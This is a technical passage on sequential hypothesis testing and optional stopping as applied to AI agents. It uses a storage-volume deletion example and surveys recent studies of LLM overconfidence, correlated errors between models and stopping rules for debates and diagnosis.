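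Statisticians have since gone well beyond these cases. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) credits T. L. Lai with a general framework for testing composite hypotheses.

### When a cap cuts the test short

Wald's test has no upper limit on the number of checks, but an agent usually has one. With a cap of seven, 11 per cent of volumes are still undecided after the last check. The error rate then depends on what the agent does with those volumes.

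If the agent asks the owner about volumes still undecided after seven checks, it wrongly deletes 1.4 per cent of in-use volumes, slightly fewer than before. If it follows the majority of the checks instead, the error rate rises to 3.6 per cent, because the cap forces decisions on the volumes with the weakest evidence. An undecided volume has a lead of only one after seven checks, so the evidence is 4 to 1 and the forced decision is wrong one time in five.

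Both versions average 4.4 checks. The one that follows the majority meets the 5 per cent target with fewer checks than the uncapped test. The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem allows this because the majority version's error rate is above 1.5 per cent. Accepting more errors in return for fewer checks may be sensible for sorting emails, but asking is better before deleting storage, provided somebody is there to answer.

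### Choosing which check to run

So far the agent has had only one kind of check, but real agents choose among several. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) starts from a scientist with the same kind of choice, whose early experiments are tentative and whose views become more definite as data come in. Later researchers call this problem active hypothesis testing.

Chernoff's solution relies on Kullback–Leibler information, which is the average amount that a check adds to the running total in favour of the true hypothesis. This amount generally depends on which hypothesis is true. The storage check used so far adds an average of 0.83 per report, in natural logarithms, whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent can also look for a service attached to the volume, and would find one on half of the volumes in use but on only 1 per cent of unused ones. This second check adds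 1.61 on average if the volume is in use, because finding a service is nearly conclusive. It adds only 0.64 on average if the volume is unused, because finding no service is only weak evidence that the volume is unused.

The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it chooses its next check as if the hypothesis currently favoured by the evidence were true. It runs the ordinary check if the volume looks unused and searches for a service if the volume looks in use. With more than two hypotheses, the agent picks the check, or the random mixture of checks, that gives the most information against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. If some checks use more resources than others, it compares the information they give per unit of resource.

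A later survey, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973), explained in what sense this is optimal. As the penalty for each observation approaches zero, no other procedure can do better in one state of the world without doing worse by an order of magnitude in another. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended the result beyond a finite list of possible states.

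Agents rarely run enough checks for that guarantee to mean much, and Chernoff acknowledged the weakness with small samples. His procedure gives a guess based on two or three observations as much weight as one based on hundreds, so it can begin by repeating an experiment that reveals little. He described simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot on two problems, one of which was to find the odd coin in a group. At error rates around 5 per cent, a method from Box and Hill did better. It chooses the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most, using an approximation to simplify the calculation. An agent could perhaps reduce the problem by running each kind of check once before it starts to favour some over others. The optimality guarantee also fails when there is no gap between the hypotheses, as when the agent must decide which of two error rates is higher and they may be almost equal.

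### Asking several models a yes-or-no question

In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language models. Their system decides between two possible answers to a question, such as whether a code patch is ready to run. It can ask any of several models, which differ in price, speed and accuracy. A model may also be better at recognising one answer than the other. The system updates the probability of each answer after every response and stops when one answer is probable enough.

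The optimal policy can be unmanageable because in the worst case it uses every available model. But Li and colleagues prove that a policy using only two models is nearly optimal when the permitted error is small. One model supplies the most evidence relative to its fees and waiting time when the answer is yes, and the other does so when the answer is no. The system consults the first while the evidence favours yes and the second while it favours no.

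Using a single model can be much worse than using the pair. In one of the paper's examples, two models cost the same and respond equally fast, but each yields five times as much evidence when one answer is correct as when the other is. Relying on either model alone costs three times as much as using both, or thirteen times as much if the penalty for waiting grows with the square of the delay.

Li and colleagues also found that when each response is only slightly informative and the permitted error is very small, the best fixed plan uses four times as many responses, on average, as the best sequential one. A fixed plan has to be long enough to allow for an unlucky run of responses, and it uses its full length every time. For the storage checks, which are much more informative, the ratio is about 3.7 when the permitted error is very small and 2.3 when it is 1.5 per cent.

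The researchers tested the two-model policy with 18 language models on μ-MATH, a benchmark of 1,084 university-level mathematics problems. Each problem came with a proposed solution that the models had to judge correct or incorrect. The researchers compared the policy with an approximately optimal one that could use all 18 models. With a linear penalty for waiting, the gap between them was usually a few per cent at strict error targets. It was largest at a target of 10 per cent, the loosest they tried.

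These runs were simulations, though. Li and colleagues measured how often each model was right, then generated each response at random to be right at that rate. A simulated model that misjudges a solution is therefore no more likely to misjudge it when asked again. A real model may well repeat its mistake, in which case its second answer should count for much less. The experiment is good evidence that two models can do nearly as well as 18 when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they do.

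### Ending a debate between models

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used Wald's test to decide when to stop debates between live models, which usually run for a fixed number of rounds. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, answered a question and then debated it in rounds. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as judge and scored how closely the answers agreed, from 0 to 1. Morandi set both error targets at 5 per cent and capped the debates at eight rounds.

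To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, Morandi needed to know how scores are distributed when the debaters settle on a right answer and when they settle on a wrong one. He estimated both distributions from 40 questions for each benchmark, then ran the test on 200 others.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | One round, majority vote | 99.0% | 3 |
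| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.06 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | One round, majority vote | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Wald's test | 94.2% | 31.96 |

On the arithmetic questions, the test stopped 98 per cent of debates after one round and used about a quarter of the calls that five rounds would have taken. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. But a simple vote used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate, so it would have been best to skip the debate on these questions.

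The error targets probably had little effect on these questions either, because in practice the test accepted any near-perfect score. In an example that Morandi traces, all three models gave the right answer, the judge scored their agreement at 1.00, and the running total went straight to 266.7, far past the boundary of 2.94. Taken literally, one score from one judge was worth odds of more than 10¹¹⁵ to 1. The number comes from the shape of the fitted curves near a perfect score. The curve for wrong answers can't have been fitted to much data, because at 99 per cent accuracy, 40 questions would contain fewer than one wrong answer on average.

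On the multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the debaters agreed just as firmly when they were wrong (an average score of 0.95 in the calibration debates) as when they were right (0.93), so the score was almost useless for judging whether an answer was correct. The running total hardly moved, and 99.5 per cent of debates went to the cap, at about twice the cost of five rounds. Morandi treats this as a kind of success, since the test did not stop early on an uninformative signal. A rule that stopped when the judge reported strong agreement would have ended most of these debates immediately, with no warning that the agreement was uninformative.

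A developer can get that warning before running the debates. The information per round, estimated from the calibration questions, is at most about 0.10. Dividing the expected total at stopping, 2.65, by that figure gives about 26 rounds, more than three times the cap.

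## What an agent may count as a piece of evidence

In Morandi's test, a single score counted as almost conclusive because the likelihood ratio was badly estimated. Any agent that applies a formal test risks the same kind of error, because these tests require likelihood ratios and an agent has only log files, web pages and its own statement that it is 90 per cent sure.

### Estimating a ratio from past cases

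A developer can estimate a check's ratio by running it on cases where the answer is already known. For the storage check, the cases are volumes that are certainly in use and volumes whose owners have confirmed that nobody needs them. The developer records how often the check comes back clear for each kind of volume, preferably using the agent's reading of the output so that its misreadings count towards the check's error rate.

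Suppose the check comes back clear for 40 of 50 unused volumes and 10 of 50 in-use ones. The estimated ratio is then 0.8/0.2 = 4, the figure used so far. But with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 7.1, and multiplying the ratios for several reports compounds the error. If the true ratio were at the low end, four clear reports would favour "unused" by only 26 to 1.

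The developer can allow for this by averaging over all the clear-report rates that the record leaves plausible. Suppose that every rate was equally plausible beforehand, and that the record covers equal numbers of unused and in-use volumes, of which a and b came back clear. The ratio for k clear reports in a row is then

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{a+1+i}{b+1+i}$$

| Past cases of each kind | Odds after one clear report | Odds after four | Clear reports needed to reach 99 to 1 |
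|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 6 |
| 50 | 3.7 to 1 | 136 to 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 4.0 to 1 | 238 to 1 | 4 |
| Rates known exactly | 4 to 1 | 256 to 1 | 4 |

The odds fall short of 256 to 1 because a run of clear reports is some evidence that the check misses in-use volumes more often than it did in the recorded cases. The formula also works for a check that has never reported an in-use volume as clear, where simple division would give an infinite ratio and make one clear report conclusive. With ten cases of each kind, and eight clear reports among the unused volumes, the formula gives 9 to 1.

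None of this helps if the past cases differ from the ones the agent will meet. A record may contain few volumes like the one that an accounting job reads once a month, because busy databases are the easiest to identify as in use.

### When four reports are worth one

Multiplying the ratios of single checks is valid only if the checks are independent. In general, the ratio for a second report has to take the first into account:

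$$\frac{P(r_1,r_2\mid \text{unused})}{P(r_1,r_2\mid \text{in use})} = \frac{P(r_1\mid \text{unused})}{P(r_1\mid \text{in use})} \times \frac{P(r_2\mid r_1,\text{unused})}{P(r_2\mid r_1,\text{in use})}$$

Suppose all four storage checks read the same stale index. Once the first comes back clear, the other three will too, whether or not the volume is in use, so each of those three has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the volume is unused stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. An agent that treats the checks as independent will calculate odds of 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent, and delete the volume. With a loss of 99 for a wrong deletion, the expected loss at the correct odds is 19.8 for deleting the volume and 0.8 for leaving it alone.

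Even slight dependence between checks can cause most of this damage. Suppose one in-use volume in 20 is missing from the index, so every check on it comes back clear. The checks are otherwise independent, and each still comes back clear for a fifth of in-use volumes overall. The odds now peak at 9.5 to 1 after three clear reports and fall to 8.1 to 1 after four, because a long run of clear reports is more likely for an in-use volume missing from the index than for an unused one. The agent can never reach 99 to 1 with these checks. Separate records for each check would not reveal the problem, so the developer also needs to record how often all the checks come back clear for the same in-use volume.

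When an agent researching on the web rewords a query and sends it to the same search engine, it is searching the same index again. If ten sites copy one press release, they will repeat its claim whether it is true or false, so the last nine add almost no evidence. A page counts as a separate piece of evidence to the extent that it rests on something new, such as its author's own measurements. An agent can estimate how many separate pieces it has by tracing pages to their original sources and counting those.

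### Asking the same model again

Repeated answers from one model are also dependent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million estimates of quantities that people can only guess at roughly. They used 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current models. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ into the number of independent answers that N answers are worth:

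$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Thirty answers from one model provided as much evidence as 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models, with a correlation of 0.591, provided as much as 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. The answers to a question varied independently around a wrong value, which averaging can't correct. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers by 93 per cent but left the shared error unchanged.

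Lower correlations still reduce how much evidence repeated attempts provide. By the same formula, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) shows that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

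The effective number is only a rough guide, since it describes average error and an agent needs odds. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models the dependence directly, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Predictions that included the measured correlations matched committees' results better than predictions that assumed independence (an R² of 0.97 against 0.84). The paper's theoretical analysis shows that, because of shared errors, adding members cannot reduce a majority vote's error rate below a certain level.

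*VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases to estimate how much another verdict would add to those it already has. It reduces each estimate to allow for uncertainty, divides it by the price of the call, and makes the call that scores highest. It stops when one answer is probable enough, and gives no answer if no remaining call is worth making. A repeat call to the same model added least, and a call to a model from another family added about seven times as much. With about 5,120 calls, the system judged 1,497 items with a balanced accuracy of 65.4 per cent, while making five calls for every item covered 1,024 items with an accuracy of 63.8 per cent. The gain is small, and much of the study uses artificially corrupted verdicts.

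### What stated confidence is worth

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it succeeds at about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent. A developer could compare a calibrated model's stated confidence directly with a threshold, but recent measurements on multi-step tasks show large gaps between models' stated confidence and their success rates.

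*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model to review the result and estimate the chance it was correct. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small, and newer models have since replaced the others in the table.

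| Study | Model | Average stated confidence minus actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 points (73% stated, 35% actual) |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points (77% stated, 22% actual) |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points (61% stated, 27% actual) |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 13 to 15 points |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B | 22 to 24 points |
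| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 38 to 41 points |

If a model were always too confident by the same amount, a developer could correct for it, as Ding and colleagues did by rescaling. But rescaling can't help if the model is equally confident about its successes and its failures. A common measure of how well confidence separates the two is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and the reviewers in the programming study scored only 0.51 to 0.58, so their confidence was weak evidence. Asking them to look for bugs first made them less overconfident. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad work, and rescaling could have done the same. The request may have improved the AUROC for the other two models, though the samples were too small to be sure.

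It also matters when the agent gives its estimate. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, the largest of them Kimi K2.6, mostly on questions that need long web searches. Confidence at the end of a run had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, neither confidence nor any other signal they tried exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence applied to a search they didn't finish. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), two mid-sized models, one Qwen and one Llama, stated confidence above 84 per cent at the step where they made their first error.

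Searching can raise an agent's confidence without justification. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88 per cent without search to 95 per cent after it was trained to search. On competition mathematics, training it to run code lowered the figure from 97 to 87 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B is small and old, so the result needs repeating on current agents.

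Training can improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of simulated household tasks. The average gap between its confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

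An agent can be perfectly calibrated without having checked anything. Suppose 99 of every 100 volumes in an account are unused. An agent that states 99 per cent for every volume, without looking at any, is perfectly calibrated and meets the threshold for deletion. But it would state the same figure for the live database. By the earlier calculation, one ordinary check at that point is worth 0.594, so the agent should run it unless the downside of checking is greater than that. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on what the agent has found out about the volume in question, which a confidence figure doesn't show.

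### Ten diagnoses and a choice to wait

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer when they first have enough evidence. They divided 1,050 published medical case reports into single findings, about 26 per case. A model sees ten candidate diagnoses, one correct and nine plausible but wrong, and then receives the findings one at a time. After each finding it must wait or answer, and an answer is final. It is told to answer as soon as the findings rule out every other candidate.

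Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) independently marked the decisive finding in each case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, the decisive finding was the 21st. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and judged that 94 per cent were marked accurately.

The nine models tested were four Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. All are open-weight, several are small, and newer models have superseded the Qwen3 and Kimi ones.

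| Model | Answered too early | Answered at the decisive finding | Answered later | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 30.9% |

The models that least often answered too early were also the ones that most often gave no answer. The results improve if answers within two findings of the marked point count as correctly timed, but Qwen3-8B still answered too early in 96 per cent of cases.

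Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the bad timing. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each candidate diagnosis as its next word, which is different from asking it to state its confidence. In runs that reached the decisive finding, the correct diagnosis had an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

Letting models reason in writing before each action made them answer sooner. Each of the seven models tested this way answered too early in at least 94 per cent of cases. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of submitted answers that were correct fell from 70.5 to 28.5 per cent. Written reasoning helped a small model stop at the right time in Ding and colleagues' box game, but that model was given the probabilities it needed.

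The order of the findings also mattered, although under Bayes' rule the same findings should lead to the same probabilities in any order. Shuffling the findings that came before the decisive one changed the outcome in 29 to 53 per cent of cases. Some of that is unavoidable, because a model that stops early sees different findings in each order. But even when a model received all the same findings in both orders and held similar beliefs, the outcomes usually differed in 6 to 21 per cent of cases. Reassigning the letters that label the diagnoses changed 10 to 29 per cent of outcomes. Much of the instability may therefore have little to do with evidence.

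In 318 cases, the researchers added a finding that pointed weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis. When the added finding came early, the strong version reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. Stronger evidence for a wrong diagnosis should make that diagnosis more probable at first. But even after all the original findings had arrived, the wrong diagnosis had a probability 4 to 13 points higher with the strong version than with the weak one, which is harder to justify.

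A further test repeated an old finding in one run and inserted an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on the weather, in another. Neither adds evidence, yet the model's next response differed between the two runs in 5.5 to 34.4 per cent of comparisons. Duplicated pages and search results may therefore affect what an agent does, though the comparison can't show whether the repetition or the remark caused the difference.

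Feng and colleagues reran the cases that a model had answered too early, this time making it wait for the decisive finding. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 points. In real use, the location of that finding isn't known in advance, so they also built a harness that doesn't need it. The harness gives the model notes on how to tell similar diseases apart and has it propose a diagnosis. A separate call to the same model then reviews the proposal and must quote findings that support it. The harness blocks the answer unless the review accepts it and the quotations match the patient's record exactly. The exact match confirms that the quoted findings are in the record, but a model still judges whether they are sufficient.

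Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, from 34.2 to 85.3 per cent. Its unanswered cases fell from 59.8 to 8.4 per cent, while its early answers hardly changed. Much of the benefit came from better medical information, since removing the notes reduced accuracy more than removing the review did in tests on 200 cases. The reduction in early answers is uncertain because, without the harness, Kimi K2.6 answered early in 49.6 per cent of cases in this comparison but in 17.0 per cent in the first experiment.

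### Requiring confidence and coverage separately

Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, built a diagnostic agent that has to request each part of a patient's record. When it tries to finish, the harness applies two conditions:

$$H(t) < \tau_H(t) \quad \text{and} \quad V(t) > \tau_V(t)$$

H is the entropy of the agent's stated probabilities, which is low when one diagnosis dominates. V is the share of the record's available sections that the agent has opened. The harness sends the agent back to gather more evidence if H is too high, even when the agent has read widely, or if V is too low, even when the agent is confident.

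Both conditions are crude. The entropy comes from the agent's own stated probabilities, which have the problems described above, and a section the agent opens may contain nothing useful. The thresholds also loosen as the run goes on. After step 5, the entropy limit rises by 0.05 bits a step, a total of 2.25 bits by the cap of 50 steps. By then, an agent whose belief is evenly divided among four diagnoses would meet the entropy condition, because its entropy is 2 bits. The required coverage falls by one percentage point a step after step 10, to a minimum of 10 per cent.

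The researchers tested seven models on 100 cases from each of three collections. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or since superseded. On cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right diagnosis from a list 53 per cent of the time as a single agent and 66 per cent with the full system. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 18 to 44 per cent.

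Only part of that improvement comes from the stopping rule, because the full system also gives the agent specialised roles and access to medical literature. With these but no stopping rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 62 per cent and Qwen3-8B 30 per cent. The rule therefore accounted for 4 points of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 13-point gain and 14 of Qwen3-8B's 26-point gain. Across all models and collections, the rule added an average of 3.5 points when the agent chose from a list and 3.1 when it had to name the diagnosis itself. Leaving the rule out did not improve the score in any of the 42 comparisons, but the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in only four.

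## The bias that comes from checking after every step

The diagnostic harness built by Zeng and colleagues applies its conditions every time the agent tries to finish. Repeated testing gives an agent more chances to pass by luck, so a test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time when run once will be wrong more often if the agent runs it after every step and stops at the first pass. Statisticians use the term optional stopping for ending data collection based on the results so far.

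### A 5 per cent test, run many times

An ordinary significance test starts from a hypothesis of no effect, for example that two drugs work equally well. It produces a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If they fix the sample size beforehand and test once, they will reject a true hypothesis 5 per cent of the time.

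In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how testing repeatedly as data accumulate affects the false-positive rate. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the rates in the second column below, for two equally good treatments and equally spaced looks at normally distributed data. The third column shows what the rate would be if every look used entirely new data.

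| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive | Chance if every look used new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The real rates rise more slowly because each look mostly re-examines old data. They still tend to 100 per cent because the old data gradually lose their influence. The test depends on a z-score, which is the distance between the observed average and the no-effect value, measured in standard errors. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, the new z-score is

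$$z_{100n} = 0.1\,z_n + 0.995\,z_{\text{new}}$$

where the last term comes only from the added data. The researchers therefore have almost a fresh 5 per cent chance of a false positive. With unlimited data they get unlimited fresh chances, and one of them eventually succeeds. But each one takes a hundred times as much data as the last, which is why even 1,000 looks bring the rate only to 53 per cent.

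A stricter fixed level only delays this, because the z-score keeps returning to values near √(2 ln ln n), which grows without limit, though very slowly (the law of the iterated logarithm). I. J. Good joked that a researcher could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes the remark in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (Error Statistics, 2013).

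Researchers can correct for repeated looks by lowering the significance level for each one. According to Pocock, ten looks at a level of 1.06 per cent each give an overall false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and five looks need a level of 1.58 per cent. He applied the five-look level to a lymphoma trial, supposing that its organisers had planned five analyses. At the fifth, the p-value was between 0.0158 and 0.05, so the difference between the treatments was not significant at the 5 per cent level overall. Such care was unusual at the time. Of 40 cancer trials in a survey he described, 33 had analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

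Pocock's correction requires researchers to set the maximum number of looks at the data in advance, which an agent often can't do. Tests based on e-values don't need that number. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a simulation in which 100 uncorrected looks gave false positives in 37.6 per cent of studies, compared with 2.2 per cent for an e-value procedure.

Repeated checking inflates the false-positive rate less when each result is just yes or no, because a few such results can rarely produce a small p-value. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, gives a false-positive rate of 10.7 per cent after 20 looks at such data, compared with 24.8 per cent for normally distributed data.

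The storage checks are of this kind. Suppose the agent tests the hypothesis that a volume is in use, and each check on an in-use volume has a 0.2 chance of coming back clear. If the agent runs ten checks and tests once at the end, it needs at least five clear reports to reject the hypothesis, which happens for 3.3 per cent of in-use volumes. If it tests after each of the ten checks and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it wrongly rejects the hypothesis for 8.1 per cent. For example, it stops after two checks if both come back clear, because the p-value is then 0.04.

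### Estimates that end on a high

Optional stopping also biases estimates. Suppose an agent checks an unused volume until it gets three clear reports in a row, then records the share of its checks that came back clear. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the first three reports are all clear in 51 per cent of runs, and the agent stops there and records 100 per cent. Across all runs, the recorded rates average 86.5 per cent.

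The average is too high because the agent stops after a lucky start, so no later reports correct the recorded rate. After an unlucky start it collects more reports, which bring the recorded rate back towards the true rate.

A developer who uses an agent's past runs to estimate how reliable its checks are will get the inflated figure by averaging the rates from separate runs. Dividing all the clear reports on unused volumes by all the checks on those volumes avoids the bias, because longer runs then count for more. This estimate approaches the correct 80 per cent as runs accumulate.

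In other cases the estimate itself needs adjusting. If someone takes observations until the sixth success, and that happens on the hundredth trial, the unbiased estimate of the success rate is 5/99 rather than the obvious 6/100. If the same person had planned 100 trials from the start and seen six successes, the unbiased estimate would have been 6/100. A speaker pointed out the 5/99 estimate in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a discussion led by Leonard Savage in 1959.

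### Do stopping rules change the evidence?

That example troubles many statisticians because the same 100 results lead to different estimates depending on what the experimenter planned. Significance tests also depend on the plan. Suppose an agent gets three clear reports followed by a sign of use. If it had planned exactly four checks, the p-value for "in use" is 0.027, the chance of at least three clear reports in four. If it had planned to stop at the first sign of use, the p-value is 0.008, the chance that the first three reports are all clear. At the 1 per cent level, the agent would reject "in use" only under the second plan.

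The likelihood ratio is 16 under both plans. A stopping rule can use only what the agent has seen, so given the same data, the chance of stopping is the same under either hypothesis. The rule therefore multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor under each hypothesis, and that factor cancels in the ratio.

According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually observed. Two sets of results with the same likelihood ratios are therefore the same evidence, whatever stopping rule produced them. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage drew this conclusion for Bayesian statistics in 1963, writing that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation" (quoted in Rouder, 2014).

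Supporters of the principle have two further arguments. The first is that a stopping rule is only the experimenter's private intention, which shouldn't alter what the data show. The second comes from a 1966 article by Jerome Cornfield, quoted in *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018). A researcher who has tested once at the 5 per cent level and failed to reject the null hypothesis has already used up the whole permitted error rate. Any further test would push the total above 5 per cent, so no later evidence, however strong, could count as a rejection at that level.

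Armitage accepted the mathematics at the 1959 discussion but drew the opposite lesson. If someone deliberately stopped once the results were far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." Mayo answers the argument from intentions by arguing that a researcher who tries again and again has done something different, because the procedure was more likely to produce a false positive. That answer is especially strong for an agent with an enforced rule, because the rule is in the harness's code, where anyone with access can read it.

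Checking after every step can also mislead a Bayesian. Suppose an experimenter keeps sampling until a 95 per cent interval for some quantity excludes zero. Even if the true value is zero, this will eventually happen, for the same reason that the repeated significance test eventually rejects. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior over every possible value gets the same interval and must give 95 per cent probability to a range that excludes the truth. Mayo quotes James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who defended the likelihood principle, as admitting that the experimenter has brought the Bayesian to this belief "honestly".

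In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when a Bayesian can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. This is impossible with ordinary probabilities, which are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole. The Bayesian's current probability must then equal the average of the probabilities they might end up with, so those can't all be higher. A flat prior over an infinite range violates countable additivity. A Bayesian with such a prior might even pay to avoid free evidence, which is another exception to Good's theorem.

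### The storage volume, with no limit on checks

For the storage volume, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the agent has only two hypotheses with known probabilities. Suppose the volume is in use, and the agent means to keep checking until the odds for "unused" reach 64 to 1. On average, each further check multiplies the odds by

$$0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$$

Checking again therefore doesn't raise the average odds, which stay at 1 no matter when the agent stops. If the agent reached 64 with probability q, those runs would contribute 64q to the average, so q can't exceed 1/64. It equals 1/64 here, because the odds land exactly on 64 in the successful runs and shrink towards zero in the rest. An agent determined to delete the volume will fail 63 times out of 64, even with unlimited checks. Wagenmakers and Gronau write in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*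 that a researcher who waits for evidence to support a false alternative "is likely to wait in vain".

The odds also keep their ordinary meaning when the agent checks them after every report and stops once they reach 64 to 1. If half of 10,000 volumes are in use, all 5,000 unused ones eventually reach those odds, along with about 78 of those in use, a ratio of about 64 to 1.

All of this depends on the agent's assumption that a check on an in-use volume has a 0.2 probability of coming back clear. In the next table, the agent still assumes 0.2, but the true rate may be higher.

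| True rate of clear reports on an in-use volume | Chance of reaching 64 to 1 with exactly three checks | Chance of ever reaching 64 to 1 with unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 100% |

Optional stopping makes errors in the likelihoods far more harmful. If the true rate is 50 per cent, as it is for the volume that an accounting job reads once a month, an agent that can stop after any check is certain to make a wrong deletion, given enough checks. An agent that always makes exactly three checks does so one time in eight.

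*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) helps explain why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. The claim that Bayesian methods "handle" optional stopping can mean three things: that the odds don't depend on the stopping rule, that they are calibrated whenever one stops, or that the false-positive rate stays limited. With the correct likelihoods, all three hold for the volume. With a true rate of 50 per cent, the odds still don't depend on the stopping rule, but they are wrong, and nothing limits the false-positive rate.

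Most real problems also involve unknown quantities, such as how often checks miss a database that is rarely used. A Bayesian gives each one a prior, often a default chosen for convenience. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) varied simulations that Rouder had used to defend optional stopping. They found that Bayesian methods can lose their resilience to optional stopping under default or pragmatic priors, which analysts use in most practical applications. The effect ranges from none to severe, depending on the type of prior. For the storage agent, a prior over miss rates keeps the odds calibrated on average if miss rates vary across the volumes it meets as the prior describes. It does not protect a particular volume whose miss rate is unusually high.

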